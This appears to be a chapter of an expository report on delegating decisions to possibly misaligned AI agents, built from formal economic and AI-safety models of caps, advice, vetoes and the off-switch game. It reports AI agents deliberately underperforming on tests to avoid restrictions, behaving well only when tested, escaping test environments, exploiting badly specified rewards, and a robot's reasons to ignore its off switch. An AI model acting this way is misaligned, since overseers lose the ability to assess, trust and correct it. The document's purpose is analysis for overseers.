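An overseer usually has to estimate the local error. Gans argues that organisations facing serious harm or legal liability don't act on their best estimate alone, and describes a more cautious rule. The overseer delegates a task only if

estimated error + k × uncertainty ≤ tolerance,

where a larger k means more caution. Suppose her tolerance is 10, her estimate of the error is 6 and her uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, is 3. With k = 2 the total is 12, so she keeps the task.

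Under the payoffs used so far, this is a mistake, because only the average error matters and the task is worth 0.4. Caution can make sense if harm grows faster than the error, as with the support team's wrong bills. Gans also considers payoffs that subtract a multiple of the squared ratio of error to tolerance. For example, if the multiple is 1 and she knows that the error is 6, the task is worth 1 − 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.04, and she should delegate it. If the error instead averages 6 with a standard deviation of 3, the squared term averages 0.45, so the task is worth −0.05 and she should keep it. For the same reason, an overseer with a low tolerance may prefer an agent that has a worse average but makes fewer large errors.

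The cautious rule can also keep her from noticing improvement. If she never delegates the tasks she is unsure about, she gets no evidence of how well the agent does them, and may go on refusing after a new version has become good at them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. The model understates the value of caution, because in it a new version is never worse at any task.

### Without expected utility

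The results on delegating every decision assume that the overseer and the agent both maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* acknowledges that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with the context. It defends the assumption by arguing that if broad delegation is hard to justify even for a rational agent that the overseer understands, it will be harder still to justify for an opaque one.

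That seems right when an overseer delegates every decision. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. An overseer who ranks the three consistently, without ties, must disagree with it about at least one pair. If the agent has to choose between those two, it will choose the one she likes less. An agent with circular preferences therefore can't meet the requirement, whatever its values are.

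For one kind of task, she may not need to assume that the agent has stable beliefs and values. In the box examples, the expected payoff depends only on how often the agent opens the box in each case. She could learn that from a record of its choices without knowing what it believes or values. The assumption matters when she wants to predict choices she has not seen. An agent with stable beliefs and values that turns down one bet will also turn down a bet it considers worse. If the agent's choices change when someone rewords the request, she can't rely on this and may have to treat differently worded requests as different kinds of task.

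The overseer may not maximise expected utility either. In the example with the $400 loss, the misaligned agent is worth about $23 per box before its fee, but in one case out of 12 it opens a box that loses her $400. An overseer who judges by the worst case would rather leave the box shut, even if the agent charged nothing. She would accept an agent that charged nothing and had the same information and her own values, because it would open the box only after ruling out the $400 loss. Misalignment that loses an expected-utility maximiser $6 per box therefore makes this overseer refuse to delegate.

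## When the agent may not share the overseer's aims

The server agent is always biased toward a few servers too many, and its overseer can plan for that. An agent with a different goal could use its skill to work against her, so she has to estimate both the agent's ability and the probability π that it pursues her goal. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that may bluff about its confidence. In that model, a user decides whether to delegate based on the agent's reputations for ability and honesty.

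### Competence raises the stakes

If π is the probability that the agent is aligned, G the gain from an aligned agent and H the harm from a misaligned one, the expected value of delegating is πG − (1 − π)H. The break-even value of π is H/(G + H), as in the record-deletion example but with alignment in place of accuracy. Both G and H depend on the agent's competence. If they grow in proportion to it, the break-even π stays the same, but the overseer has more to gain and lose. If H grows faster than G, she needs to be more confident that a more competent agent is aligned before she uses it.

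The table illustrates this with invented numbers. G equals the agent's competence, q. H also equals q in one case and equals 4q² in the other. The overseer is 75 percent sure that the agent is aligned.

| Competence q | Break-even π if H = q | Value of delegating if H = q | Break-even π if H = 4q² | Value of delegating if H = 4q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 67% | 0.125 |
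| 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 80% | −0.25 |

The overseer should always prefer the more competent agent if harm grows in proportion to competence, but she should refuse the most competent agent, and only that one, if harm grows faster than competence.

How harm and gains change with competence depends on the job. A half-competent attempt to break out of a secure system usually fails, so the harm may stay close to zero until the agent is good enough to succeed, and then jump. Gains can jump too, since a program that almost works may be useless. If gains grow faster than harm as competence rises, the overseer needs less trust in the agent's aims to give it the same discretion.

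G also depends on how well the overseer would do without the agent. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives a break-even rule of the same form for an AI model that can work alone or consult an outside source. The source must be more likely to be reliable to be worth consulting if unreliable help would do more damage or if the model is already good at the task.

A better-aligned model can still be riskier than its predecessors. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers, its best-aligned model so far. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A model does harm through its own misaligned actions only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so Anthropic assesses the likelihood of each separately. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, but skill in software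 and hacking makes success more likely by helping the model get around restrictions. In a hypothetical case where an attempt becomes half as likely but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half.

According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic found the model so reliable that the company often gave it wider access than earlier models and checked on it less often. This gave the model more opportunities to do harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a more careless novice would because the guide can take them to places a novice could never reach.

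These are a company's judgements about its own product, and they don't show how fast harm grows with competence. In a later assessment, published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. So the rating can rise because the overseer is less sure of a model's behaviour, even if she has learned nothing new about its skill.

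### Two opposite effects of underestimation

An overseer who underestimates an agent's skill at the task sets G too low and gives it too little discretion, but underestimating its capacity for harm sets H too low and leads the overseer to give it too much.

Suppose again that π is 75 percent. If G and H are both 1, delegating is worth 0.5, but an overseer who thinks G is only 0.25 expects to lose 0.06, so she refuses. If G is 1 and H is 4, delegating loses 0.25, but an overseer who thinks H is 1 expects to gain 0.5, so she delegates.

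The same mistaken belief can lead an overseer to delegate too much or too little. Suppose she mistakes the best agent in the table for the worst. If harm grows faster than competence, she delegates expecting to gain 0.125 and loses 0.25. If harm grows in proportion to competence, she is right to delegate but expects too little from delegating. If setting up the agent took effort worth 0.2, she would then turn down an agent worth 0.5.

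Evidence about one kind of skill can mislead an overseer about the other. Agents' abilities are uneven, so a coding agent that fails to fix half its assigned bugs may still be able to get out of its test environment. Finding a gap in a security setting may be easier for it than understanding an old billing system. The overseer needs to estimate G and H separately, because a single estimate of competence that errs on the low side is cautious about G but reckless about H.

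### When bias changes with capability

An agent could also cause such a mistake on purpose. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an overseer who tests an agent and then sets its cap. The agents in their main example all observe the right action, x, perfectly. They differ in reach, the highest action they can take, and their bias depends on their reach. An agent can deliberately fail a test but can't pass one that is beyond its reach. The paper cites evidence that AI models have deliberately underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

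If agents with greater reach are less biased, they have nothing to gain by hiding their reach. Suppose one agent can manage at most 85 servers and has a bias of 0.3, and another can manage all 100 and has a bias of 0.2. The overseer would like to cap the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.8. The stronger agent won't pretend to be weaker, because that would lower its cap, and the weaker one can't pass the test for the higher cap. The overseer can therefore do as well as if she knew everything about both agents.

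With the biases swapped, the overseer would like to cap the stronger agent at 0.7 and the weaker one at 0.8. But the stronger agent can fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with reach, the overseer cannot do better than setting one cap for every agent, so testing does not help her. If the two agents in the example are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.745.

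It therefore matters whether more capable AI systems tend to be better or worse aligned, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that alignment can improve as capability rises, but Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, which suggests that it can also get worse.

Bergemann and colleagues also give a rule for an overseer who can't learn the bias from tests but has probabilities for its possible values. As long as none of those values is above the resulting cap, the best cap is

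1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias).

If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the cap is about 0.78, slightly below the 0.80 for a known bias of 0.2. By the paper's formulas, the overseer's expected loss is 0.033. If she knew which bias the agent had and set the cap accordingly, her expected loss would fall only to 0.031.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias can even lower the expected loss when the average bias is large. A known bias of 0.4 gives an expected loss of 0.0747, while a bias equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 gives 0.0726. This happens because the cap already restrains the more biased agent, while the less biased one uses its discretion well.

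These small differences come from a model in which even a biased agent wants a higher action when x is higher, so its aims partly agree with the overseer's. An agent that wants the opposite of what the overseer wants is much more dangerous.

### Delegating to a possible saboteur

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an agent that either shares the overseer's goal or tries to leave her as badly off as possible. The agent decides which patients receive a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who is harmed is worth −1, and not treating someone is worth 0. The overseer knows each group's *base rate*, the share of its patients who would benefit, but not which patients they are. The agent can tell who would benefit as well as its inputs, such as scans or clinical notes, allow.

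The overseer has two safeguards. She can fix the treatment rate, so that the agent chooses which patients in a group to treat but not how many. A hospital can check this rate even if it can't judge the individual decisions. She can also limit what the inputs reveal, by withholding some data or making it less precise. In the model, she sets this limit by choosing a minimum and maximum for any patient's chance of benefiting, given the inputs.

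Fudenberg and Liang score each design by a weighted average of its best case, with an aligned agent, and its worst case, with a hostile one. The weight on the worst case, η, reflects how cautious the overseer is.

In the main example, the base rate is 4/9 and η is 5/8. Out of 900 patients, 400 would benefit from treatment and 500 would be harmed. With unrestricted inputs, the agent knows exactly which patients would benefit. The obvious treatment rate is 4/9, which allows the agent to treat 400 patients. An aligned agent treats the 400 who would benefit, and a hostile one treats 400 of the 500 who would be harmed.

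| Design | Patients treated | Result if aligned | Result if hostile | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted inputs, rate 4/9 | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Restricted inputs, rate 1/6 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

Per patient, the unrestricted design scores −1/9, so the overseer would do better without the agent.

Treating 40 patients instead of 400 divides both the possible gain and the possible loss by ten, so lowering the treatment rate doesn't solve the problem. With unrestricted inputs, each treatment is worth 1 if the agent is aligned and −1 if it is hostile, because the agent can use the same data to find patients who would benefit or patients who would be harmed.

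The same holds when most patients would benefit. If the base rate is 70 percent, treating everyone is worth 0.4 per patient. An agent that must leave 30 percent untreated raises this to 0.7 if it is aligned and lowers it to 0.1 if it is hostile, a gain or loss of 0.3. A different treatment rate changes the size of the possible gain and loss, but they remain equal. With unrestricted inputs, the overseer should therefore not use the agent at all if η is above 1/2.

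### Limiting what the agent can know

In the restricted design, the inputs can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but never that the patient's chance is below 1/3. For example, they could show that 150 patients are certain to benefit and that the other 750 each have a one-in-three chance.

An aligned agent treats the 150 and gains 150. A hostile agent also has to treat 150 patients, so it picks them from the other 750. It can't tell which of these would be harmed, so on average it helps 50 and harms 100, a net loss of 50. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. The score is 1/36 per patient, the highest any design can reach with this base rate and this η.

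Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best limits are always one-sided like this. In a group where most patients would be harmed, the agent's job is to find the exceptions, so the overseer lets the inputs reveal clear benefit but may stop them from revealing clear harm. An aligned agent that treats only patients who are certain to benefit doesn't need signs of harm, while a hostile agent would use them to choose whom to harm. In a group where most patients would benefit, the overseer does the reverse.

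Fixing the treatment rate is still useful when the agent is hostile. With unrestricted inputs and a fixed rate, a hostile agent would treat 400 of the 500 patients who would be harmed by treatment. Without a fixed rate, it would treat all 500. Instead of fixing the rate, the overseer could ask the agent for predictions and treat everyone it predicts will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang show that this is never better than fixing the rate, because a hostile agent could then also influence how many patients she treats.

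It is harder to know how much the inputs reveal. If the overseer doesn't understand how scans relate to outcomes, she can't easily tell whether a blurred scan still reveals who would be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as her choice and leave deriving them from real data to later work. A capable agent may also reconstruct what she withheld, as the hiring software in Korinek and Balwit's example inferred race from names and addresses. If she underestimates this ability, she will think her limits are tighter than they are.

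#### Which decisions to hand over first

An overseer with several groups of patients can choose to use the agent for only some of them. Fudenberg and Liang find that she should start with the groups whose base rates are closest to 1/2, where she is least certain whether to treat a patient. For each of their three example groups, the table gives the value of η above which she should stop using the agent.

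| Age group | Base rate | Highest η at which she uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

Input limits protect the overseer better in some groups than in others. Patients' chances must average to the base rate, so she can't raise the lowest possible chance above it. In the youngest group, she can blur the inputs until even the worst patients appear to have almost a 4/9 chance. Each treatment by a hostile agent then loses little more than 1/9 on average (5/9 minus 4/9), while each treatment by an aligned agent gains 1. That risk is worth taking unless she puts nine times as much weight on the worst case as on the best.

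In the oldest group, each treatment a hostile agent gives causes a loss of about 0.8, even under the strictest useful limits. In the middle group, the default is to treat everyone and the agent decides whom to leave out, so a hostile agent causes a loss of about 0.4 for each patient it wrongly leaves out.

The value of using the agent shrinks as η approaches these cutoffs. For the 900 younger patients, the best design is worth 25 when η is 5/8 but only about 3 when η is 0.8, because the inputs then reveal so little that the agent can identify few patients to treat. A very cautious overseer may reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify using the agent.

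This result agrees with the uncertainty principle, that an agent should get more discretion where the right action is harder to predict. However, the ordering by distance from 1/2 assumes that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. Otherwise the break-even probability replaces 1/2, and the distance from it needs rescaling. Fudenberg and Liang leave out groups whose base rates lie between 1/2 and the break-even probability. This omission is serious for a risky AI agent, because if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, their ordering doesn't cover tasks with base rates between 50 and 90 percent.

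They also leave out partly aligned agents, and overseers who learn from results over time.

### Knowing only how large the bias could be

Many misaligned agents would probably lean in one direction by an unknown amount rather than set out to do harm. An overseer might know only that the bias is at most 0.5 and that x is between 0 and 1. *Delegation without Priors*, by He and colleagues, derives a worst-case rule designed for this situation. The rule has a low default, a gap above it and, in some draws, a higher range with random ends.

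When the agent's bias is exactly 0.5, the best default is about 0.41, and the gap extends from there to about 0.59. If x is 0, the agent would like to take 0.5, which is halfway between the default and the top of the gap, so it accepts the default. If the overseer permitted 0.5, the agent would take it and she would be worse off. As x rises, the agent wants a higher action and eventually prefers one above the gap to the default. The gap therefore keeps the action low when x is low but still lets the agent respond when x is high.

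Randomness protects the overseer from any single bad case. The earlier lottery fixes the action at 1/4 one time in three and otherwise permits anything from 1/2 to 1. If x is 0, her loss is 1/16 with the fixed action and 1/4 with the range. If x is 1, the losses are 9/16 and 0, respectively. Her expected loss is 3/16 in both cases. The full rule, with its default and gap, lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.166.

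How much she gains from this depends on the bias. The table is calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Bias b | Default | Top of the gap | Worst-case loss, best fixed rule | Worst-case loss, best random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.250 | 0.166 |
| 0.7 | 0.472 | 0.928 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

With a bias of 0.1, the gap is too narrow to matter, and the overseer might as well leave the agent free. The rule is most useful for a bias of around 0.5, where neither full freedom nor a fixed action works well.

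The overseer can also run the rule as an application process. She draws the lowest action in the higher range by lottery and announces it, and the agent either keeps the default or applies for the higher range. If it applies, a second lottery decides whether it gets that range. He and colleagues compare this with how firms approve investments, where a manager can keep the routine budget or make the case for a much larger one. An AI agent's permission system could run both lotteries automatically.

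#### Why an upper bound is enough

The overseer doesn't need to know the exact bias. He and colleagues prove that if she knows only that it is between 0 and 0.5, the rule for a bias of 0.5 is still the best she can do in the worst case. This holds even if the bias varies with x in a way she can't predict.

To see why, suppose the agent wants to take 0.8. If its bias is 0.5, the overseer wants 0.3, and her expected squared loss is 0.166 by the paper's formulas. If it has no bias, she also wants 0.8, and her expected loss is 0.084. For any bias in between, she wants something between 0.3 and 0.8. Her expected loss is a U-shaped function of what she wants, so it is highest at one end of that range and can't exceed 0.166. No other rule can guarantee her a smaller loss, because the bias might be 0.5.

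An upper bound on the agent's bias is probably easier to find than the exact bias. A company might not know how strongly its server agent prefers extra capacity, but it could find from its records that the agent has never asked for more than 30 servers beyond what was needed. The result requires that the bound hold in future and that the bias be upward, so it gives no protection against an agent that sometimes wants too few servers or one that wants the website to fail.

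Knowing a little more about x can change the best rule. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies an overseer who knows the average value of x but nothing else about how often each value comes up. If this average is above the bias, the best rule has no gap. The agent chooses freely up to a cap that the overseer draws at random, which guarantees the overseer more than any fixed cap. If she knew exactly how often each value came up, a random cap could never beat the best fixed one.

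Jia also finds that caps should be higher and less variable when the average is higher, and lower and more variable when the bias is larger. Two overseers with the same agent could therefore need quite different rules just because one trusts a figure for average traffic and the other doesn't.

### Whether worst-case reasoning is too cautious

A rule designed for the worst case can do badly on average. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and every value of x is equally likely. The standard cap of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.054 and a worst-case loss of 0.09. In an illustrative calculation from He and colleagues' formulas, their rule lowers the worst-case loss to 0.081 but raises the average to 0.077. That is a poor trade-off for an overseer with years of traffic data, but it makes more sense for one who has just entered a new market and doesn't know which values of x to expect.

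Worst-case reasoning doesn't always mean less discretion. In the model by He and colleagues, an overseer who considers only the worst case and chooses among fixed rules can do no better than to leave an agent with a bias of 0.3 completely free, while one who cares about averages caps its choices. Refusing to delegate isn't safe in this model, because an agent that can't respond to a very high or low x also causes a loss. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, leaving patients untreated is always safe, so an overseer who considers only the worst case never uses the agent, even if she is 99.9 percent sure it is aligned.

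Fudenberg and Liang avoid this by giving the best case some weight, but they don't say how an overseer should choose that weight. One natural choice is to set η equal to 1 − π, the probability that the agent is misaligned. This works well in the example with 900 patients, because the same set of patients produces both the best and the worst result, and only the agent's goal differs. But an η of 5/8 then means that the agent is more likely to be misaligned than not. By their formula, an overseer should restrict the inputs for this group only if the probability of misalignment is above about 28 percent. An overseer who is 90 percent sure that the agent is aligned should give it all the data. This again assumes that mistakes do no more harm than successes do good.

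The overseer has more reason to assume the worst about the agent's behaviour than about the facts of the case. A hostile agent would look for the most damaging action she permits, whereas traffic doesn't adapt to exploit her cap. She should therefore assume that a misaligned agent would do as much harm as it can, but not that the agent is misaligned or that x will take its worst possible value. Fudenberg and Liang's model always combines the worst agent with the worst facts, and they suggest separating the two in future work.

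To compare expected values, the overseer has to estimate π, which is hard because a hostile agent may behave well whenever it expects a test. How much this matters depends on the size of H relative to G. If they are equal, an overseer who can't tell whether π is 90 or 99 percent should delegate either way. If H is a million times G, as it might be for permission to delete a company's only copy of its customer records, π has to be above 99.9999 percent for delegation to be worthwhile. No realistic test could establish that, so she should refuse whether she uses expected values or considers only the worst case.

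## Delegating, asking for advice or keeping a veto

An overseer who won't let an agent decide can still use what it knows. She can ask for its advice and then decide for herself, or let it propose actions and keep the right to reject them. Both arrangements give her the final decision, but they may not be safer than delegation. An agent that expects her to correct for its bias may tell her less, and a veto protects her only if she can distinguish bad proposals from good ones.

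### Why a biased agent's advice loses detail

Suppose the agent that knows how many servers the website needs, but wants ten more, can only give advice. The overseer then rents whatever number she thinks best. If she believed its reports, it would say 40 when the site needs 30. Once she realised this, she would subtract ten from every report, and the agent would have to add 20 to get its way. However much she subtracts, the agent does better by adding ten more than that, so she can't rely on any exact figure it gives.

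The adviser can still convey some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the adviser in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Ottaviani (2000) works this out for the squared-loss model in *The Economics of Advice*. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can send only two believable messages, "30 or fewer" and "more than 30". The overseer responds with the middle of the reported interval, 15 or 65 servers. If the site needs exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the site needs fewer, the agent prefers 15, and if it needs more, 65, so the agent has no reason to lie about which interval is correct.

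Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so the advice is vaguest when the site is busiest. The overseer's expected loss is 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 servers. That is better than the error of 29 if she always rented 50, but much worse than the error of 10 if she let the agent decide.

The table, calculated from Ottaviani's formulas, compares expected losses for several levels of bias. An overseer who ignores the agent has an expected loss of 0.0833.

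| Bias b | Messages the agent can send | Advice | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

In this model, full delegation beats asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. A delegated action is always off by the agent's bias, b, but it responds to everything the agent knows. An overseer who asks for advice makes the best use of what she hears, but she learns too little for this to be the better choice. At a bias of 0.27, the agent can't tell her anything believable, yet she should still let it decide rather than choose a fixed action herself.

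Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that an overseer prefers to delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty about the facts. If she already knows that the site needs between 40 and 60 servers, she can rent 50 and typically be off by about six, so an agent that always rents ten too many would do worse than she would alone. In the squared-loss model, full delegation beats deciding alone only if the range of possible needs is at least about 3.5 times the bias.

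The choice between advice, full delegation and capped delegation matters less when the agent is less competent. In Ottaviani's analysis, an agent with bias b whose signal is correct with probability q can give useful advice only if q is above 4b. In an illustrative calculation with b = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the loss is 0.071 for advice, 0.063 for full delegation and 0.061 for capped delegation. Most of the loss at this level of competence comes from the agent's own errors, which are the same under all three.

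### Whether an AI adviser behaves this way

Advice loses detail in these models because the agent adjusts its reports to how the overseer uses them. An AI agent might not make this adjustment. If training left it with a fixed habit of asking for ten servers too many, whatever the overseer did, she could subtract ten each day and get the right number. Advice would then beat every form of delegation. She can't count on the habit staying fixed if later training rewards the agent for getting the number it asks for.

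An AI adviser may also serve many users, some of whom will follow it literally. Ottaviani studied an adviser that can't tell these users from careful ones, who correct for its bias. If half of the users are careful, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 recommends 20 servers too many. The careful users subtract 20 and get the right number, while the others rent 20 too many and have a loss of 0.04. The careful users make things worse for the others, because if nobody were careful, the adviser would recommend only ten too many and everyone's loss would be 0.01. Ottaviani makes the simplifying assumption that recommendations can go beyond the normal range of actions, and he suspects that the result may not hold without it.

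None of this applies to claims that the overseer can check. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call information "hard" if the other party can verify it immediately and at no cost, and "soft" if it is only a suggestion. A coding agent that reports a bug can attach a test that fails because of it. The server agent could send its overseer the traffic data, although she may not know how to read them. Asking for evidence instead of a recommendation is often the simplest way to learn more from a biased adviser, though it could still choose which evidence to show.

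### Getting better advice

The overseer can also improve soft advice by limiting her own choices. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied an overseer who can't commit to following the agent's report but can rule out some of her own decisions before she hears it. She does best to keep decisions that are each slightly closer to what the agent wants than the one she would prefer after hearing the report. The agent then has less reason to exaggerate, and the overseer may do better than she would by delegating.

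If the bias is 0.2, an agent giving ordinary advice tells her only whether the site needs more than ten servers, and she rents 5 or 55. If she instead limits herself to renting either 29 or 71, the agent will tell her truthfully whether the site needs more than 30. Her loss falls from 0.061 to 0.039, slightly below the 0.040 for full delegation. A cap reduces the loss further, to 0.029, but requires her to accept whatever the agent picks below it. A company could limit itself to two options by setting up only two server configurations.

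Advice has another advantage if the agent chooses what to find out. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), the facts that determine the agent's favourite action only partly overlap with those that determine the overseer's. An agent with the power to decide learns only the facts it needs to pick its own favourite. The overseer would discount advice based on those facts, so an agent that has to persuade her in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both, and advice then beats delegation. A coding agent with permission to deploy might check only that the tests pass, while one that has to convince a reviewer might also check how the change affects customers.

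### When the overseer doesn't know the bias

In Dessein's model, the overseer knows which way the agent is biased. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, made the bias uncertain and found that keeping control and asking for advice can then be better than delegating.

One of Ottaviani's examples shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want ten servers too many or ten too few. If it asks for 60, the site might need 50 or 70. The overseer doesn't know which way to correct the request, so her best guess is 60. She therefore does what the agent asks, and it has no reason to exaggerate. She follows every request between 10 and 90, and treats lower requests as 10 and higher ones as 90. Her expected loss is about 0.0087, the same as for delegation with the best limits and lower than the 0.010 for full delegation.

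This depends on the two biases cancelling out. Ottaviani conjectured that if the agent is biased upward on average, Dessein's result still holds when the bias is small. An overseer who has no idea whether a new agent is too cautious or too bold may therefore do well to ask for its advice and take it literally. If she suspects a bias in one direction, she has more reason to delegate with a cap.

### Advice from an agent that may be hostile

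Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider an agent that is honest with a known alignment probability π and otherwise reports whatever would harm the overseer most. The overseer chooses how to respond to each report to get the best expected result against this worst case. Dworczak and Smolin prove that it is always best for her to take reports within some *trust region* at face value and treat any report outside it as the closest report on its boundary. The closest report is the one whose recommended action would serve her best if the original report were true.

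Suppose an agent reports the probability that a new software release is broken, and the overseer decides what share of the release to roll back. Under squared loss, she should roll back a share equal to the probability. If honest reports are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and π is 90 percent, a formula in the paper gives a trust region from about 24 to 76 percent. When the agent reports 60 percent, she rolls back 60 percent of the release, but when it reports 95 percent, she rolls back only about 76 percent.

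The upper limit is the average chance that the release is broken when the agent reports a high number. Out of 1,000 reports, 900 are honest, and about 215 of these are above 76 percent, with an average of 88. The other 100 come from a hostile agent. In about 50 of those cases, the release is probably sound, with an average chance of 25 percent that it is broken, so the agent reports a high number to cause a needless rollback. Averaged over all 265 high reports, the chance that the release is broken is 76 percent.

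In this illustration, hostile reports and the overseer's caution together add 0.036 to the loss she would have with an honest agent. Believing every report would add 0.058, and ignoring the agent would add 0.083. The region shrinks to between 36 and 64 percent if π is 75 percent. Even if π is 99 percent, she should never act as if she were more than 92 percent sure.

An agent that reports on a yes-or-no question is useless if π is 50 percent or less, because a hostile agent can lie often enough to cancel out the truth. This is harder to do when there are more possible answers. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten modules and the agent knows which one. Even if π is 20 percent, the module it names is at fault at least 20 percent of the time, twice the rate of a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N possible answers, an agent can be worth consulting when π is just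 above 1/N.

That low threshold requires a decision that responds to small changes in belief. If the overseer can only act or not act, and has no information of her own, she should either follow every report or ignore them all. She should follow them if π is above

max(L, G) / (L + G),

where G is the average gain from the cases in which acting helps, and L is the average loss from those in which it does harm, both averaged over all cases. Suppose a correct deletion of a customer record gains 1, a wrong one loses 9, and the agent knows which are correct. If half of the records should go, G is 0.5 and L is 4.5, so π must be above 90 percent. If nine in ten should go, G and L are both 0.9 and the threshold falls to 50 percent. If 99 in 100 should go, it rises again to 92 percent, because she could safely delete everything without asking. As in Fudenberg and Liang's model, a possibly hostile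 agent is most useful where the overseer is most undecided, but this version also covers mistakes that do more harm than successes do good.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest using the same rule in radiology. Doctors would use a model's moderate estimates of the chance of cancer directly, but would want further tests before treating a near-certain estimate as conclusive. A hospital would need to know π and how often an honest model gives each estimate to calculate the exact limits. It could follow the general advice to act cautiously on extreme reports with less information, but it would lose some of the value of an honest agent that is often sure and right.

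### Keeping a veto

With a veto, the agent proposes an action and the overseer can only accept or reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the overseer worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the company keeps 50 servers if she rejects the server agent's proposal. If the agent always asked for exactly what it wanted, a request for 55 would reveal that the site needs 45. She would reject it, because 50 is closer to 45 than 55 is. She would reject every request between 50 and 70 for the same reason. An agent that wants 65 therefore has to settle for 50 or ask for more than it wants, so its proposals lose detail just as its advice did.

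*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition that, if a rejection leads to a default action d, full delegation is better than a veto whenever the bias is at most (1 − d)/3. For a default of 50 servers, the limit is about 0.17, so an overseer facing a bias of 0.1 should give up the veto.

Mylovanov also shows that the overseer can make the veto work by choosing the default herself. Suppose a rejection means that the company rents 90 servers. The agent asks for what it wants up to 90, and she approves because a rejection would leave the company with even more unneeded servers. The outcome is the same as with a cap of 90, but she has to give up nearly all of her power to intervene. If she could also reject a request and rent 50 instead, she would do so too often, and the agent would distort its requests again.

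Companies can't always choose the default. When someone rejects a coding agent's change, the code usually stays as it was. That default may be a good one. In the model in Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2005), a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the agent from going ahead with low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. This result seems to fit optional code changes, many of which are not worth making. Dessein's result fits the server decision better, because the company has to rent some number of servers and 50 is usually wrong.

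### The off switch and the human's judgement

Dessein's overseer learns about the case only from what the agent says. A veto is more valuable if she has information of her own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a situation. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of U, which the human knows.

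The benefit of waiting for the human, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where p(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. As an illustration, suppose U is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 5, because the robot acts only when U is 10, and Δ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with a human who always chooses correctly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad. A robot of this kind has no reason to disable its off switch. Since it shares the human's goal, Δ is also what the switch is worth to her.

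Human errors reduce that value. In the illustration, if the human makes the wrong choice more than 37.5 percent of the time, the robot does more good by acting at once. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, any chance that the human will wrongly stop it makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. If the human's choice is unrelated to U, the switch never helps, because stopping at random can't be better than both acting and staying off.

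*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the game so that chance first determines the value of the action. It describes the original result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. The robot's uncertainty is therefore hard to rely on, because it shrinks as the robot learns more about what people want. If the robot also notices how often people make mistakes, it has more reason to ignore them.

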